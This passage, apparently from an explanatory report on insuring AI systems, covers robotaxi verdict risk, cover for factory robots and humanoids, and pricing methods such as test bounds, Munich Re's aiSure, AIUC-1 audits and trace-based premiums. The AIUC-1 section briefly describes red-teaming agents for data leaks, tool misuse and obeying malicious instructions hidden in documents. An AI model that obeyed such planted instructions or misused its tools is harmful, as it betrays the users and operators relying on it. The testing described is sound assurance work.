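It is more useful to ask how rare such verdicts must be for the saving to survive. If claims fall by 80% and otherwise cost the same, the 4-cent pure premium drops to 0.8 cents, a saving of 3.2 cents a mile. Verdicts of $100 million would use up that saving if they came once every

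$100,000,000 ÷ $0.032 ≈ 3.1 billion miles

At the IIHS rate for human drivers, cars would be involved in about 69 fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet with 80% fewer would be involved in about 14, including crashes that somebody else caused. The saving disappears if about one of those 14 leads to a $100 million verdict. That rate seems high for ordinary crashes, but not for a series of deaths caused by a fault the company knew about.

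No fleet has driven far enough to test this. If such verdicts came once every 3.1 billion miles on average, a fleet that drove Waymo's 271.3 million miles would still have a 92% chance of avoiding one.

There is some evidence against the warning. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, a larger fall than the 82% for all injury crashes, so its remaining crashes should cause less severe injuries on average. Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten injuries, the $20,000 claims fall by 80% and the $1 million claims by 95%. The robotaxi insurer then expects to pay

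(9 × 0.2 × $20,000) + (0.05 × $1,000,000) = $86,000

The amount paid for the robotaxi is 41% of the $210,000 paid for human drivers with minimum cover. The robotaxi's limit is far higher, but the fall in serious injuries outweighs the effect of that limit. This estimate assumes that claims fall as crashes do, and it leaves out punitive damages and any extra anger a jury feels towards a machine or its owner.

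*Goldman Sachs predicts autonomous cars will slash insurance costs by 50%* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports the bank's estimate that insuring an autonomous car will cost about 23 cents a mile in 2040, down from 50 cents in 2025. A forecast is much weaker evidence than claims data, and this one is little help in predicting whether juries will treat companies more harshly than drivers. In Insurance Business' *Robotaxi incidents put autonomous vehicle risk models under pressure*, industry specialist Gardner says trial data still suggest that automated vehicles will be lower-risk.

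Allianz's *The future of safe and sustainable mobility* forecasts that more complex cars will raise the cost of each claim. That increase is easier to price than a verdict, because an insurer sees thousands of repair bills and can adjust its prices within a year or two. It may wait a decade for a $100 million award and still not know whether the award was bad luck.

Current evidence suggests that large verdicts are more likely to make robotaxi losses erratic than to cancel the whole benefit of safer driving. Small fleets are the most vulnerable to erratic losses. At one $100 million verdict per 3.1 billion miles, a fleet driving 5 million miles a year would expect one about every 625 years. Its expected cost is $160,000 a year, but any insurer would add a substantial loading to that amount before taking on the risk.

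The warning applies much less in Britain and Germany, where judges decide almost all injury claims and do not make punitive awards on the American scale. European underwriters still have to allow for very expensive injuries, because a claim from someone who needs care for life may be worth many millions.

### Who insures the fleets

Waymo's early cover went through the start-up Trov, and an affiliate of the reinsurer Munich Re backed the insurance, according to Insurance Insider's *Trov joins Google’s Waymo to cover self-driving cars*. Allianz gained experience with small trials, and says the driverless test fields it insures include sites in Germany, Norway and Singapore.

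In September 2026 Waymo announced a broader partnership with Allianz Partners, part of the Allianz group. Browning (2026), in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, reports that the partnership covers motor fleet insurance, general and product liability, and new forms of insurance for autonomous fleets. The companies will also work together on digital claims handling, crash research and vehicle recovery.

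Accounts differ on where the cover applies. PYMNTS reports that Allianz Partners will supply fleet and product liability insurance for Waymo's launches in London and Munich. Browning says the partnership begins in Germany and could later extend to other European markets, and mentions London only as a city where Waymo is testing and preparing a service. The cover therefore looks firm for Munich, where a commercial launch is planned for the end of 2027, but less certain for London.

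One advantage of buying fleet and product liability cover from the same group is that, if a Waymo injures someone in Munich, Allianz can pay the victim without first settling whether the operator or the software was at fault. Stefan Sellschopp, an autonomous vehicle expert at Allianz Partners, similarly argues in Allianz's *Safety, trust, and liability* that insurance should pay first and the companies should sort out recourse afterwards. The drawback is that one software fault could lead to claims under both kinds of cover, so Allianz would need a limit that applies across them.

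The companies have not published the price, limits or deductible, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk Allianz has taken. The deductible matters most. If an operator pays the first $1 million of each crash, the insurer pays nothing for claims like the example fleet's, which average $20,000. The operator then covers nearly every crash itself, and the insurer pays only when a crash costs more than $1 million. The insurer may still earn fees for handling the small claims, a service that an operator new to Germany could need more than the insurer's money.

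California lets operators meet its $5 million insurance requirement with a bond or a certificate of self-insurance instead of an insurance contract. A jury can award far more than $5 million. If an operator with only that much cover lost a $100 million verdict, its insurer would pay $5 million and the operator would pay the other $95 million. Spread over 200 million miles, that is 2.5 cents a mile for the insurer and 47.5 cents for the operator. A company as rich as Waymo's parent, Alphabet, can afford to carry that risk itself. A smaller operator would have to buy more layers of cover, probably from several insurers, each pricing an event that none of them has seen.

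## How are factory robots and humanoids insured?

Industrial robots have worked in factories since 1961, and insurers have rarely needed a special contract for them. A conventional robot arm repeats a fixed program inside a fence, and the contracts that cover a press or a conveyor belt also cover the arm. A learned policy replaces the fixed program, and a humanoid that walks among people works without the fence. Insurers in China, Japan and Britain have recently begun selling contracts for such machines, but they have very few claims to base prices on.

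### The robot behind the fence

A welding robot can swing a heavy arm at several metres a second without sensing whether anyone is in the way, so safety depends on keeping people out with a fence. Opening the gate trips a switch that triggers a safety-rated stop, meaning one whose circuit meets a set level of reliability. The circuit usually has two channels, so that one broken wire or stuck relay cannot prevent the stop.

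The main international standard is ISO 10218. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the complete installation, including its tools, fence and controls. The 2025 revision, the first since 2011, describes the required safety functions in more detail, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

A common target for a safety function is "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or less than one in 250 years for a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year. An underwriter can put this failure rate into a fault tree, but it covers only equipment faults. People also get hurt when they bypass the gate switch or work inside the fence during maintenance.

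### Four contracts, none priced by the robot

A factory with conventional robots typically relies on three ordinary contracts, and the robot's maker buys a fourth.

| Contract | What it pays for | Usual basis for the price |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or property | Repair or replacement of the robot | Value of the equipment |
| Workers' compensation | Employees' medical bills and lost wages | Payroll, by type of work |
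| General liability | Injuries to visitors and damage to other people's property | Sales or floor area |
| Product liability | Harm from a defective robot | The maker's sales |

In the United States, an injured employee usually cannot sue the employer, because workers' compensation replaces that right. The employee can still sue the robot's maker, and the workers' compensation insurer can try to recover its costs from the maker. The maker's product liability insurer can therefore face a claim from the same accident.

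None of these contracts is priced by the number of robots or the hours they run. Suppose, using invented figures, that a factory with a $6 million payroll pays $3 per $100 of payroll for workers' compensation, or $180,000 a year. It then buys ten robots, and its payroll falls to $5 million. The premium drops to $150,000, although the remaining workers now share the building with ten more machines. If the robots hurt people, the resulting claims will raise the factory's premiums through experience rating, but only after the injuries. Pricing by payroll has caused little trouble while robots have stayed behind fences.

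Ordinary insurance contracts may cover less once a learned policy controls a robot arm. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* notes that a standard business contract may pay for physical damage but not for lost production when a robot failure stops a line. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability contracts, and regulators approved more than 80% of these requests. A factory that replaced a fixed program with a learned policy could therefore lose some of its cover even if it kept the same arm.

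Axis Insurance sells a contract meant to fill these gaps for companies that make or use autonomous robots. According to PYMNTS, it covers injuries and damage from navigation or perception failures, damage from a cyberattack that takes over the controls, and production lost when a software update or sensor failure takes a robot offline. It also covers the company that assembled the system if a supplier's part was at fault.

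### A conventional controller around the learned policy

Engineers can limit the harm a learned policy can do without having to trust the policy. In a common design, the network outputs a command for each movement, and a separate safety controller restricts what the motors may do. The network cannot override this controller, which runs short, conventional code that engineers can check. The controller can limit where the robot moves, how fast it moves near people, and the force of any contact.

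The space limit works like an invisible fence. If the network commands the arm past a set boundary, the controller stops it.

To limit speed near people, a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the arm must be able to stop before they meet. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres a second and a robot that needs half a second to detect them and stop. If the arm travels another 0.3 metres while stopping and the engineers add a 0.2-metre margin, the minimum distance is

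(1.6 × 0.5) + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres

Force limits allow contact but keep it mild. The guidance that the 2025 standard took in, ISO/TS 15066, lists how hard a robot may hit each part of the body. For a brief blow to the chest, the limit is 280 newtons, about the weight of 29 kilograms. The highest safe speed is then

v = F ÷ √(μk)

F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the chest, 25,000 newtons per metre. μ (mu) is the product of the two moving masses divided by their sum. With 40 kilograms for the upper body and 15 for the arm, μ is 10.9 kilograms and v is about 0.54 metres a second. The calculation doesn't depend on the learned policy, because the controller limits the arm to that speed whatever the network commands.

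The underwriter can then base the price on the worst outcome the limits allow. Suppose a supervisor would switch off any robot that bumped into workers more than 12 times a year, and a bump within the force limit costs $500 on average because most lead to no claim. Injuries would then cost at most $6,000 a year on average. Without the limits, if each blow cost $100,000 on average, 12 would cost $1.2 million.

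Failures of the controller itself add very little to the expected cost. If it fails once per million hours and each failure goes unnoticed for an eight-hour shift, the limits are missing for 8 millionths of the time. The expected cost is 12 × 0.000008 × $100,000, or about $10 a year. All of these numbers except the failure rate are invented. The underwriter still does not know how often the network makes mistakes, but has a ceiling on the cost of injuries from them.

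The force and speed limits do not prevent every loss. The force limits assume a blunt surface, so half a metre a second is not safe if the robot is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil. The standard therefore requires engineers to assess the whole installation, including the tool and the object it handles. A robot that stays within the limits can also ruin a batch of products or drop an expensive part, and speed limits do little to prevent either. The speed limit is also no longer an independent safeguard if it relies on a neural network to recognise people.

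### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

Cutting the power to a fixed arm is usually safe because brakes clamp its joints and hold it in place. A two-legged robot falls without power because it has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright.

A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 530 joules when it falls (60 × 9.8 × 0.9). The limit for a blow to the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules. If just 1% of the fall's energy went into a bystander's chest, the blow would be more than three times the limit.

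A humanoid can instead crouch or sit down before the power goes off. But this requires working motors and a working balance controller, which on many humanoids is a learned policy. The emergency stop then depends on the software it is supposed to guard against. Hackers may also be able to interfere with the emergency stop. News On Japan's *Physical AI Brings New Promise but Raises Hacking Risks* describes a demonstration in which a dog-shaped robot suddenly fell over during a hacking attack.

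For now, an underwriter can require the operator to keep people out of reach of a falling robot. For a 1.7-metre humanoid with its arms out, that means at least 2 metres, plus an allowance for how far a person walks while the robot falls. This is practical in a warehouse aisle but not in a kitchen. The underwriter can instead insure humanoids built on a heavy wheeled base, which stay upright without power. ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance.

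### How insurers approached delivery robots

Japan's insurers had to decide how to cover robots on public pavements before humanoids were on sale. Until April 2023, Japanese law treated delivery robots as a type of moped, so motor insurance covered them during trials. A new law then put low-speed, remotely operated robots under much the same rules as pedestrians, and the industry needed a new kind of contract.

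Tokio Marine & Nichido, a large Japanese insurer, described its approach to delivery robots in its February 2023 slides, *自動配送ロボットの安心・安全な普及に向けて*. It had already taken part in a trial in the city of Tamano, where it developed insurance cover and advised on preventing trouble and responding to emergencies. Its plan for commercial services had three steps.

1. Before the service starts, the insurer's risk consultants help the operator plan safe routes and procedures.
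2. The insurer works through the accidents that could happen and matches each to a type of cover. A robot may hit a signboard, get stuck in snow or fall over when a passer-by pushes it, all of which can damage the robot. It may injure a pedestrian or knock over a shop display, which leads to liability claims. A collision may also break the refrigeration and spoil the food on board.
3. After an accident, the insurer pays the claim and suggests changes to prevention and emergency procedures.

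The second step resembles engineers' failure mode analysis, except that it starts from events on the street instead of parts of the machine. This suits a learned policy because an underwriter can consider what happens if the robot hits a cyclist without knowing why the network would steer into one. The method helps an underwriter decide what to cover, but the slides give no frequencies or costs, so the price still depends on judgment. The insurer planned to discuss terms with each customer individually.

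The same slides include a more detailed checklist for drones, which the insurer helped develop from a European method for assessing drone flights. It covers how well the operator manages safety, what a falling drone could hit on the ground, what it could hit in the air, whether the flight could violate other people's rights, such as privacy, and what losses the operator could suffer. Most of these items would also apply to a delivery robot, with pedestrians and traffic in place of aircraft.

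The insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa included two unusual terms when it began covering ZMP's delivery robots (あいおいニッセイ同和損保, *「自動運転ロボット専用保険プラン」の販売を開始*, 2023). If a hacker or a defect causes an accident and the operator is not legally liable, the insurer still reimburses what the operator spends on the victim's treatment or repairs. It also pays to transport a damaged robot to and from the repair shop, up to 10% of the sum insured. The insurer sold the plan alongside ZMP's fleet management system and intended to use operating data to develop new rates.

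### What the new contracts cost

The newest contracts cover many of the same losses, but the insurers publish little about prices.

| Cover | What it pays for | Known exclusions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokio Marine & Nichido: AI robots at work (Japan, November 2026) | Repairs, harm to others, replacement workers or rented robots | Apparently undisclosed | About 20% above conventional industrial cover |
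| Tokio Marine HCC and Adrian Flux: household humanoids (Britain, October 2026) | Damage to or theft of the robot, damage to the home, liability, emergency recovery | Apparently undisclosed | Apparently undisclosed |
| CPIC: humanoids at work (China, October 2025) | Damage from disasters and accidents, with separate liability cover for makers | Inherent or latent defects and wear; for liability, deliberate acts and war | By the day, week or month, with rates apparently undisclosed |

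Tokio Marine & Nichido now sells its AI robot cover to companies (Ziegler, *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*, 2026). The 20% figure comes from PYMNTS, which gives no premium in yen and does not explain how the insurer set it. Part of the 20% may pay for the wages of replacement workers or the rent of a substitute robot. *Shanghai launches nation's first open robot leasing platform* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) puts the rent of a basic humanoid at about 3,000 yuan ($428) a day, so renting a substitute for a month could cost about $12,800.

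An extra 20% looks small for a risk with so little history. It would be a fair price for an underwriter who saw a 90% chance that AI robots are as safe as conventional ones and a 10% chance that they are three times as costly:

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2

That is a fairly confident view, with no extra charge for uncertainty. A safety controller around the robot, a low coverage limit or strict exclusions could justify it. The insurer may also be accepting a thin margin to gain customers and claims data, as Lemonade may be doing with its discount for Teslas.

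The British contract covers robots that have barely reached British homes, so the insurer cannot base its price on British claims. According to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026), domestic humanoids should arrive in Britain from 2027, and early models are available for pre-order in the United States at about $20,000. The robot's value limits the loss from damage or theft, but a child's injury could cost far more than $20,000. Simms (2026), in *Top 100 Broker teams up with TMHCCI on first humanoid robot cover*, also lists "safe disablement" after a sudden malfunction among the benefits, which is useful because a humanoid may fall on someone if its owner simply switches it off.

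CPIC's Ningbo branch launched what the company called China's first insurance product for the commercial use of humanoids, according to (Re)in Asia's *CPIC rolls out China’s first dedicated insurance for humanoid robot applications* (2025). Daily cover suits China's rental market, where customers hire robots to dance at parties or greet guests at shop openings. Ping An, another large Chinese insurer, has tried selling insurance with the lease. (Re)in Asia's *Ping An pilots ‘insurance + leasing’ cover for embodied robots in China* (2026) reports that its contract covers both damage to the robot and liability for injuries, product quality and leaked information.

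Daily cover usually costs more than a proportional share of a year's premium. CPIC's rates are not available, but the online insurer ZhongAn (众安在线) publishes a scale for short contracts in its general property and liability lines, *附加短期费率调整保险条款（互联网 2026 版 B 款）* (2026). One to three days cost between 1% and 8% of the annual premium, and a month costs 20%. If a year's cover cost 6,000 yuan, three days would cost between 60 and 480 yuan, compared with a proportional share of 49 yuan. Twelve one-month contracts would cost 14,400 yuan.

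The higher rate for short-term cover pays for paperwork, which is much the same for three days as for a year. It also protects the insurer from adverse selection, since an owner could leave the robot uninsured in storage and buy cover only for a performance in a crowd. Because risk depends on what the robot is doing, a robot-day is a crude unit of exposure. It counts a day of waving in a lobby the same as a day of dancing among children.

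### Is a bad decision a defect or an accident?

If a humanoid misjudges a staircase and falls down it, the owner would call that an accident, but the insurer might blame a latent defect in the software. Depending on the contract, the owner may have to pay for the repair.

The damage contract from CPIC (中国太平洋财产保险), *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）条款* (2026), covers physical damage from natural disasters and accidents at the address or area named in the contract. It excludes losses caused by inherent or latent defects. Engineers use that phrase for flaws such as a crack inside a casting, and it is hard to apply to a learned robot policy. A network that misreads stairs may be working as its makers trained it, yet every other copy would misread them too. If a court treated such mistakes as latent defects, the exclusion could remove much of the cover that a buyer of an AI robot most wants.

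A separate contract covers the makers of humanoids and their parts. Under 中国太平洋财产保险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用责任保险条款* (2026), the insurer pays when a quality defect in the robot injures a third party or damages their property, and also covers the maker's legal costs. The robot's user must first claim against the maker during the insured period, so the insurer can adjust its price for the next period without waiting many years for late claims. The contract's definition of a humanoid also includes wheeled, half-body and collaborative robots, so a single rate would cover both robots that stop safely when they lose power and robots that fall.

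Other Chinese contracts are clearer about software. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025) lists falls, cybersecurity incidents and "abnormal operations" among the causes of damage that the insurer PICC covers, and TMTPOST's *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots* adds system crashes caused by algorithmic faults. Crashes are a fairly easy case because the software visibly stops working, whereas a neural network can walk a robot off a step without crashing.

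ZhongAn's (众安在线) contract for damage to robots, *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), lists collisions, overturning, falls and the operator's inexperience or negligence as covered causes. It does not list a wrong decision by the robot, but a resulting fall might be covered. Of these contracts, the company's liability contract for makers and operators of intelligent control systems, *智能控制系统责任保险条款（互联网版）*, comes closest to insuring the learned policy itself. It expressly covers injuries and damage caused by defects in how the system was designed or operates, by loss of signal or power, and by cyberattacks.

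### Very few injuries to count

Deaths caused by conventional robots are rare. Larry Layne of NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute, found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. In most cases, a robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. Assuming an average of very roughly 150,000 robots in use, that is about one death per 95,000 robot-years.

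Less severe injuries give some idea of how the risk changes when robots move around. Nathan Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. Neither study separates learned policies from fixed programs, which most of the robots probably ran.

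Humanoids have not been in use long enough for a similar count. Beinsure reports that companies shipped just over 19,100 in the first half of 2026 and could ship 60,000 in the full year. If those 60,000 worked for half the year on average, they would add 30,000 robot-years. At the death rate for conventional robots, that would mean about 0.3 expected deaths and a 73% chance of none. If humanoids were five times as deadly, the chance of no deaths would still be 21%.

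Insurers have some evidence that outsiders do not. PICC insured the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, and its staff watched the events, warned of risks and inspected damage on the spot, according to *人形机器人“上保险” 护航具身智能走出实验室* (薛, 2026). They presumably learned a good deal about falls and repairs. But experience with robots sprinting in a stadium is a poor guide to the risks of robots carrying boxes past workers, and PICC does not appear to have published its claims data.

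Insurers will probably have a usable record of repair claims long before they have one of injury claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 humanoids for a year, one in ten needs a repair, and one in 1,000 injures someone. Under the classical credibility rule, the insurer would give the 100 repair claims a weight of about 30% and the single injury claim a weight of 3%. It could soon begin to adjust its price for damage to the robot, but its price for injuries would still be almost entirely a guess.

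## What can an underwriter test when there are no claims to count?

An underwriter who has no injury claims for a new warehouse robot can still ask to see it work. Suppose its maker puts the learned policy through 10,000 test deliveries and the robot does some harm in 12 of them, for example by dropping a box. The measured failure rate is 0.12%. If the customer plans 50,000 deliveries next year and a failure costs $400 on average, the expected loss is

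50,000 × 0.0012 × $400 = $24,000

Twelve failures could also be a lucky result. If the true failure rate were about 0.19%, a test of this size would produce 12 or fewer failures only 5% of the time. An underwriter can use that rate, the 95% upper bound, as a cautious estimate, which raises the loss to about $38,900. The extra $14,900 is a charge for uncertainty about the true rate, and more testing can reduce it.

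| Test deliveries | Failures | Upper 95% bound | Cautious loss | Charge for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 3 | 0.31% | $62,000 | $38,000 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 0.19% | $38,900 | $14,900 |
| 40,000 | 48 | 0.15% | $30,500 | $6,500 |
| 160,000 | 192 | 0.14% | $27,100 | $3,100 |

Going from 10,000 test deliveries to 40,000 cuts the charge by about $8,400, so the extra tests pay for themselves in a year if each costs less than 28 cents. Simulated tests can cost that little, but tests with a real robot and real boxes probably can't. An insurer that covers many robots from different makers may also charge only part of the gap, because its overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out.

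### Fire insurers priced by inspection

Fire insurers have long priced buildings that have never burned. Under a traditional rating schedule, an inspector starts from the rate for a standard building, adds charges for faults such as exposed wiring, and gives credits for protection such as sprinklers.

Property insurers charge less in US communities with better fire protection scores. The current schedule gives each community from 0 to 105.5 points, based on its emergency communications, fire department and water supply. It descends from one that insurers introduced in 1915. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites this schedule and proposes a similar system for AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, so the proposal would help the company's business.

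Insurers also paid for tests of individual products. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because they were worried about electrical fires. UL wrote safety standards, tested equipment against them and certified what passed. An underwriter could then check for the UL mark instead of waiting for fire claims to show which products were dangerous. Electrical codes later made some of these standards compulsory. In 1996 UL introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when damaged wiring sparks, and the US code began to require them in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements in wiring and appliances probably contributed.

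Inspection suited fire insurance for several reasons, not all of which apply to learned policies. Fires were common enough for insurers to check whether the credit they gave for sprinklers was too large or too small. A sprinkler also works the same way whether or not an inspector is present, and nobody replaces it with a new version every few weeks. Trout and colleagues acknowledge the difference in pace and want AI standards to change much faster than electrical ones.

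### Munich Re guarantees an error rate

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, starting with one that detects fraud. In one version of its aiSure product, a software company promises customers that its model will catch, say, 99% of fraudulent transactions, and Munich Re pays the customers' losses if the model falls short. Another version covers companies that use their own models, such as a carmaker that checks finished cars with AI.

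The contract pays after a single error or once the error rate crosses an agreed threshold, whatever the cause, according to Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024). The customer therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or the model was defective.

Munich Re relies largely on the customer's own performance data and reviews how the customer built the model and keeps it up to date. Prosiegel (2023), in *Insuring AI*, writes that reviewers examine the data for results under stress, changes over time and differences between subsets of cases. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium. Stability matters because a model with a 1% error rate every month is less likely to cross a 1.5% threshold than one that swings between 0.2% and 3%.

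Munich Re's researchers have also worked on the estimate itself. Take a model that values houses for a bank, and count any valuation more than 10% off as a failure. If the model fails on 12 of 10,000 past sales that it has never seen, a simple form of their method treats the next sale as one more failure:

(12 + 1) ÷ (10,000 + 1) = 0.13%

*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) proves that, on average over many samples, an estimate of this kind is at least as high as the true failure probability, whatever pattern the errors follow. Because the guarantee holds only on average, the figure is less cautious than the 0.19% bound. The guarantee also requires new houses to resemble the old ones.

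Munich Re mainly insures errors above the expected number, so the price depends partly on how many cases the model handles. Suppose a quality-control model misses 1% of defective parts and the insurer pays if the miss rate exceeds 1.5% in a year. With 200 defective parts a year, chance alone would trigger a payment about one year in seven. With 10,000, chance alone would almost never trigger one, and the insurer would be covering the risk that the model or its data had changed.

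Munich Re has paid for both kinds of loss. In the Risk & Insurance interview, Berger, who led the AI insurance team, described a fraud model that by chance received more difficult cases than its training data contained. Another customer's data changed, and it took a couple of months to restore its model's performance. Up to early 2024, the team had not really seen a loss caused by a mistake by a customer's data scientists.

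Many newer products run on a general-purpose model that another company can update without warning. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* proposes that, if that model gets worse, the insurer pause the cover, loosen the guaranteed threshold or raise the fee. These responses protect Munich Re, but a pause leaves customers without cover when they are most likely to need it.

The insurer also limits how much it can lose. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes a premium that rises with the volume of use, a separate limit for each guarantee, and regular reports that could reveal a cluster of failures early. The insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million of cover in partnership with aiSure, according to The Royal Gazette. This approach works best for frequent, easily measured errors, such as a robot picking the wrong part, but injuries from robots are too rare for it.

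### Attacking an AI agent before insuring it

AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks, such as placing orders or changing a database. In 2025, AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for these agents. The standard has more than 50 requirements, covering areas such as security, reliability and privacy, and ties insurance to the results.

AIUC begins an assessment by helping the customer fix gaps in its safeguards. It then attacks the agent to see whether the agent will leak data, invent facts, misuse its tools or obey malicious instructions hidden in a document, as the Cloud Security Alliance explains. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports over 5,000 test scenarios. Finally, an accredited auditor reviews the evidence and writes a report. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, which suits changing software better than the annual questionnaires that cyber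 insurers long relied on.

Agents that do better in the audit get better insurance terms, according to Insurance Journal, but AIUC does not appear to publish how much a given result changes the premium. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks and find that only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores. They liken this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. They disclose the conflict of interest and list drawbacks of AIUC-1, including its rigidity and the burden on customers.

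AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI needs independent testers, just as people do not rely on Toyota for crash tests. But Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents it certifies. UL, by contrast, did not sell fire insurance. AIUC's customer also chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

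AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if it certified bad agents. That is a good answer if AIUC pays a large share of the claims itself, but a much weaker one if another insurer bears the losses and AIUC earns a commission on each sale.

### From test scores to a premium

Trout and colleagues also suggest a general pricing formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

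The insurer uses tests of ordinary tasks to estimate how likely a failure is. Deliberate attacks, known as red teaming, show how severe a failure could become. The system factor reflects features such as how much the agent can do without human approval, and the sector factor reflects where it works. Ideally, the insurer would measure exposure from usage data, as Lemonade does when it counts the miles a Tesla drives.

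The warehouse robot can serve as an example, since the formula does not depend on the type of machine. Suppose the underwriter takes 15% off for good safeguards, adds 20% for a busy warehouse and 10% for accumulation, and wants a 10% profit margin:

($24,000 × 0.85 × 1.2 × 1.1) ÷ 0.9 ≈ $29,900

The formula has no separate term for uncertainty about the test result. Using the more conservative figure of $38,900 instead of $24,000 would raise the premium to about $48,500.

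The 15% discount for safeguards would count the robot's emergency stop twice if the stop was on during the tests, because it has already reduced the number of failures. A discount makes more sense for things the tests did not measure, such as how quickly the operator withdraws a faulty robot. Engineers' inspections can justify large discounts even where accidents are rare. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% on the basis of safety reports.

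### A safety case for a vehicle

No practical set of tests could cover everything a car may meet on the road. UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, instead calls for the developer of an automated vehicle to produce a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place.

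The developer breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. To argue that a car will not hit people at crossings, the developer might have to show that the sensors detect pedestrians at night, that the learned policy predicts where they will walk, and that the brakes can stop the car in time. The evidence can come from simulation, track tests, road driving and engineering analysis. An independent assessor then checks the argument. The UL 4600 standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests, so two vehicles that conform to it may not be equally safe.

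UL 4600 also requires the developer to keep measuring whether its safety claims hold once the vehicle is in use. In Waymo's construction-zone incidents, for example, a count of cars entering closed lanes would have contradicted a claim that the software recognises such lanes, even if nobody had been hurt. An insurer could require the operator to report when such a count exceeds an agreed level.

The standard has no formula for turning a safety case into a premium, so the underwriter has to use judgment. One way is to change the prior estimate in the Bayesian calculation. If a convincing safety case lowered the prior estimate from 100% of the human claim rate to 70%, with the shape still 4, a fleet that had not driven a mile would get a 30% discount. The safety case would hardly matter for a fleet with the record in the Swiss Re study, because it would lower the estimate only from 20% to 19%.

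A safety case can also be persuasive and wrong. The people who write it want to show that the vehicle is safe, and they may not think of the situation that causes the first serious crash. Before giving a discount, an underwriter should probably ask the assessor which of the safety case's claims were hardest to support.

### Pricing an agent by what it does

Tests show how an agent performs in prepared situations. An insurer could also examine the agent's trace, the log of each action it took during a task. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to turn traces into prices.

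The software sorts actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It scores each action on whether anyone can undo it, how much it could affect, how uncertain its outcome is, when it happens in the task and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. It multiplies the other scores by the first, so reading a file adds almost nothing to the risk. The software then combines the trace of these actions with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the contract.

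Suppose a task has a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss, and an insurer could attribute 90% of such a loss to the agent. The customer pays a $10,000 deductible and 20% of the rest. The expected claim is

0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 × ($50,000 − $10,000) = $576

If the agent did the same thing in a test database worth $500, the loss would fall below the deductible, so the expected claim would be zero. Charging every user of the same agent the same price would therefore overcharge some and undercharge others.

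Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real logs from coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for everyone differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task, while prices based on traces differed by $569. On the real logs, they used the traces to decide when to stop an agent and call for a review, which cut the average modelled loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The method did as well as a panel of AI reviewers but sent only 18.8% of tasks for review, compared with the panel's 51.3%.

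The $569 figure is less impressive than it looks because the price is accurate partly because it uses the same rules as the losses it was tested against. The researchers wrote those rules to calculate losses themselves, since no insurer has published a set of claims caused by AI agents. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 resulting labels, but the researchers say that this does not confirm the size of the losses. In a harder test, the trace score was used to compare failed coding tasks with successful ones. Given one of each, it rated the failed task as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

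More accurate prices alone did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. It also had to add a large charge for the worst cases, and even at the highest charge tested, premiums covered claims and administration only about 80% of the time. Fewer customers bought cover at those prices.

Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined job and restricted permissions, because an insurer cannot compare the logs of an agent that might do anything. The same limit would probably apply to robots. A year of logs from robots carrying bins down the same aisles could help an insurer set a price. Logs from a household humanoid would be harder to compare, because it might cook one day and lift a child the next.

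### When the test flatters the robot

The cautious $38,900 for the warehouse robot allows only for chance. It assumes that the test deliveries resemble real ones. Suppose 9,000 of them took place on dry floors and caused 4 failures, while 1,000 on wet floors caused 8. If the customer's floors are wet 40% of the time, the expected number of failures in 50,000 deliveries is

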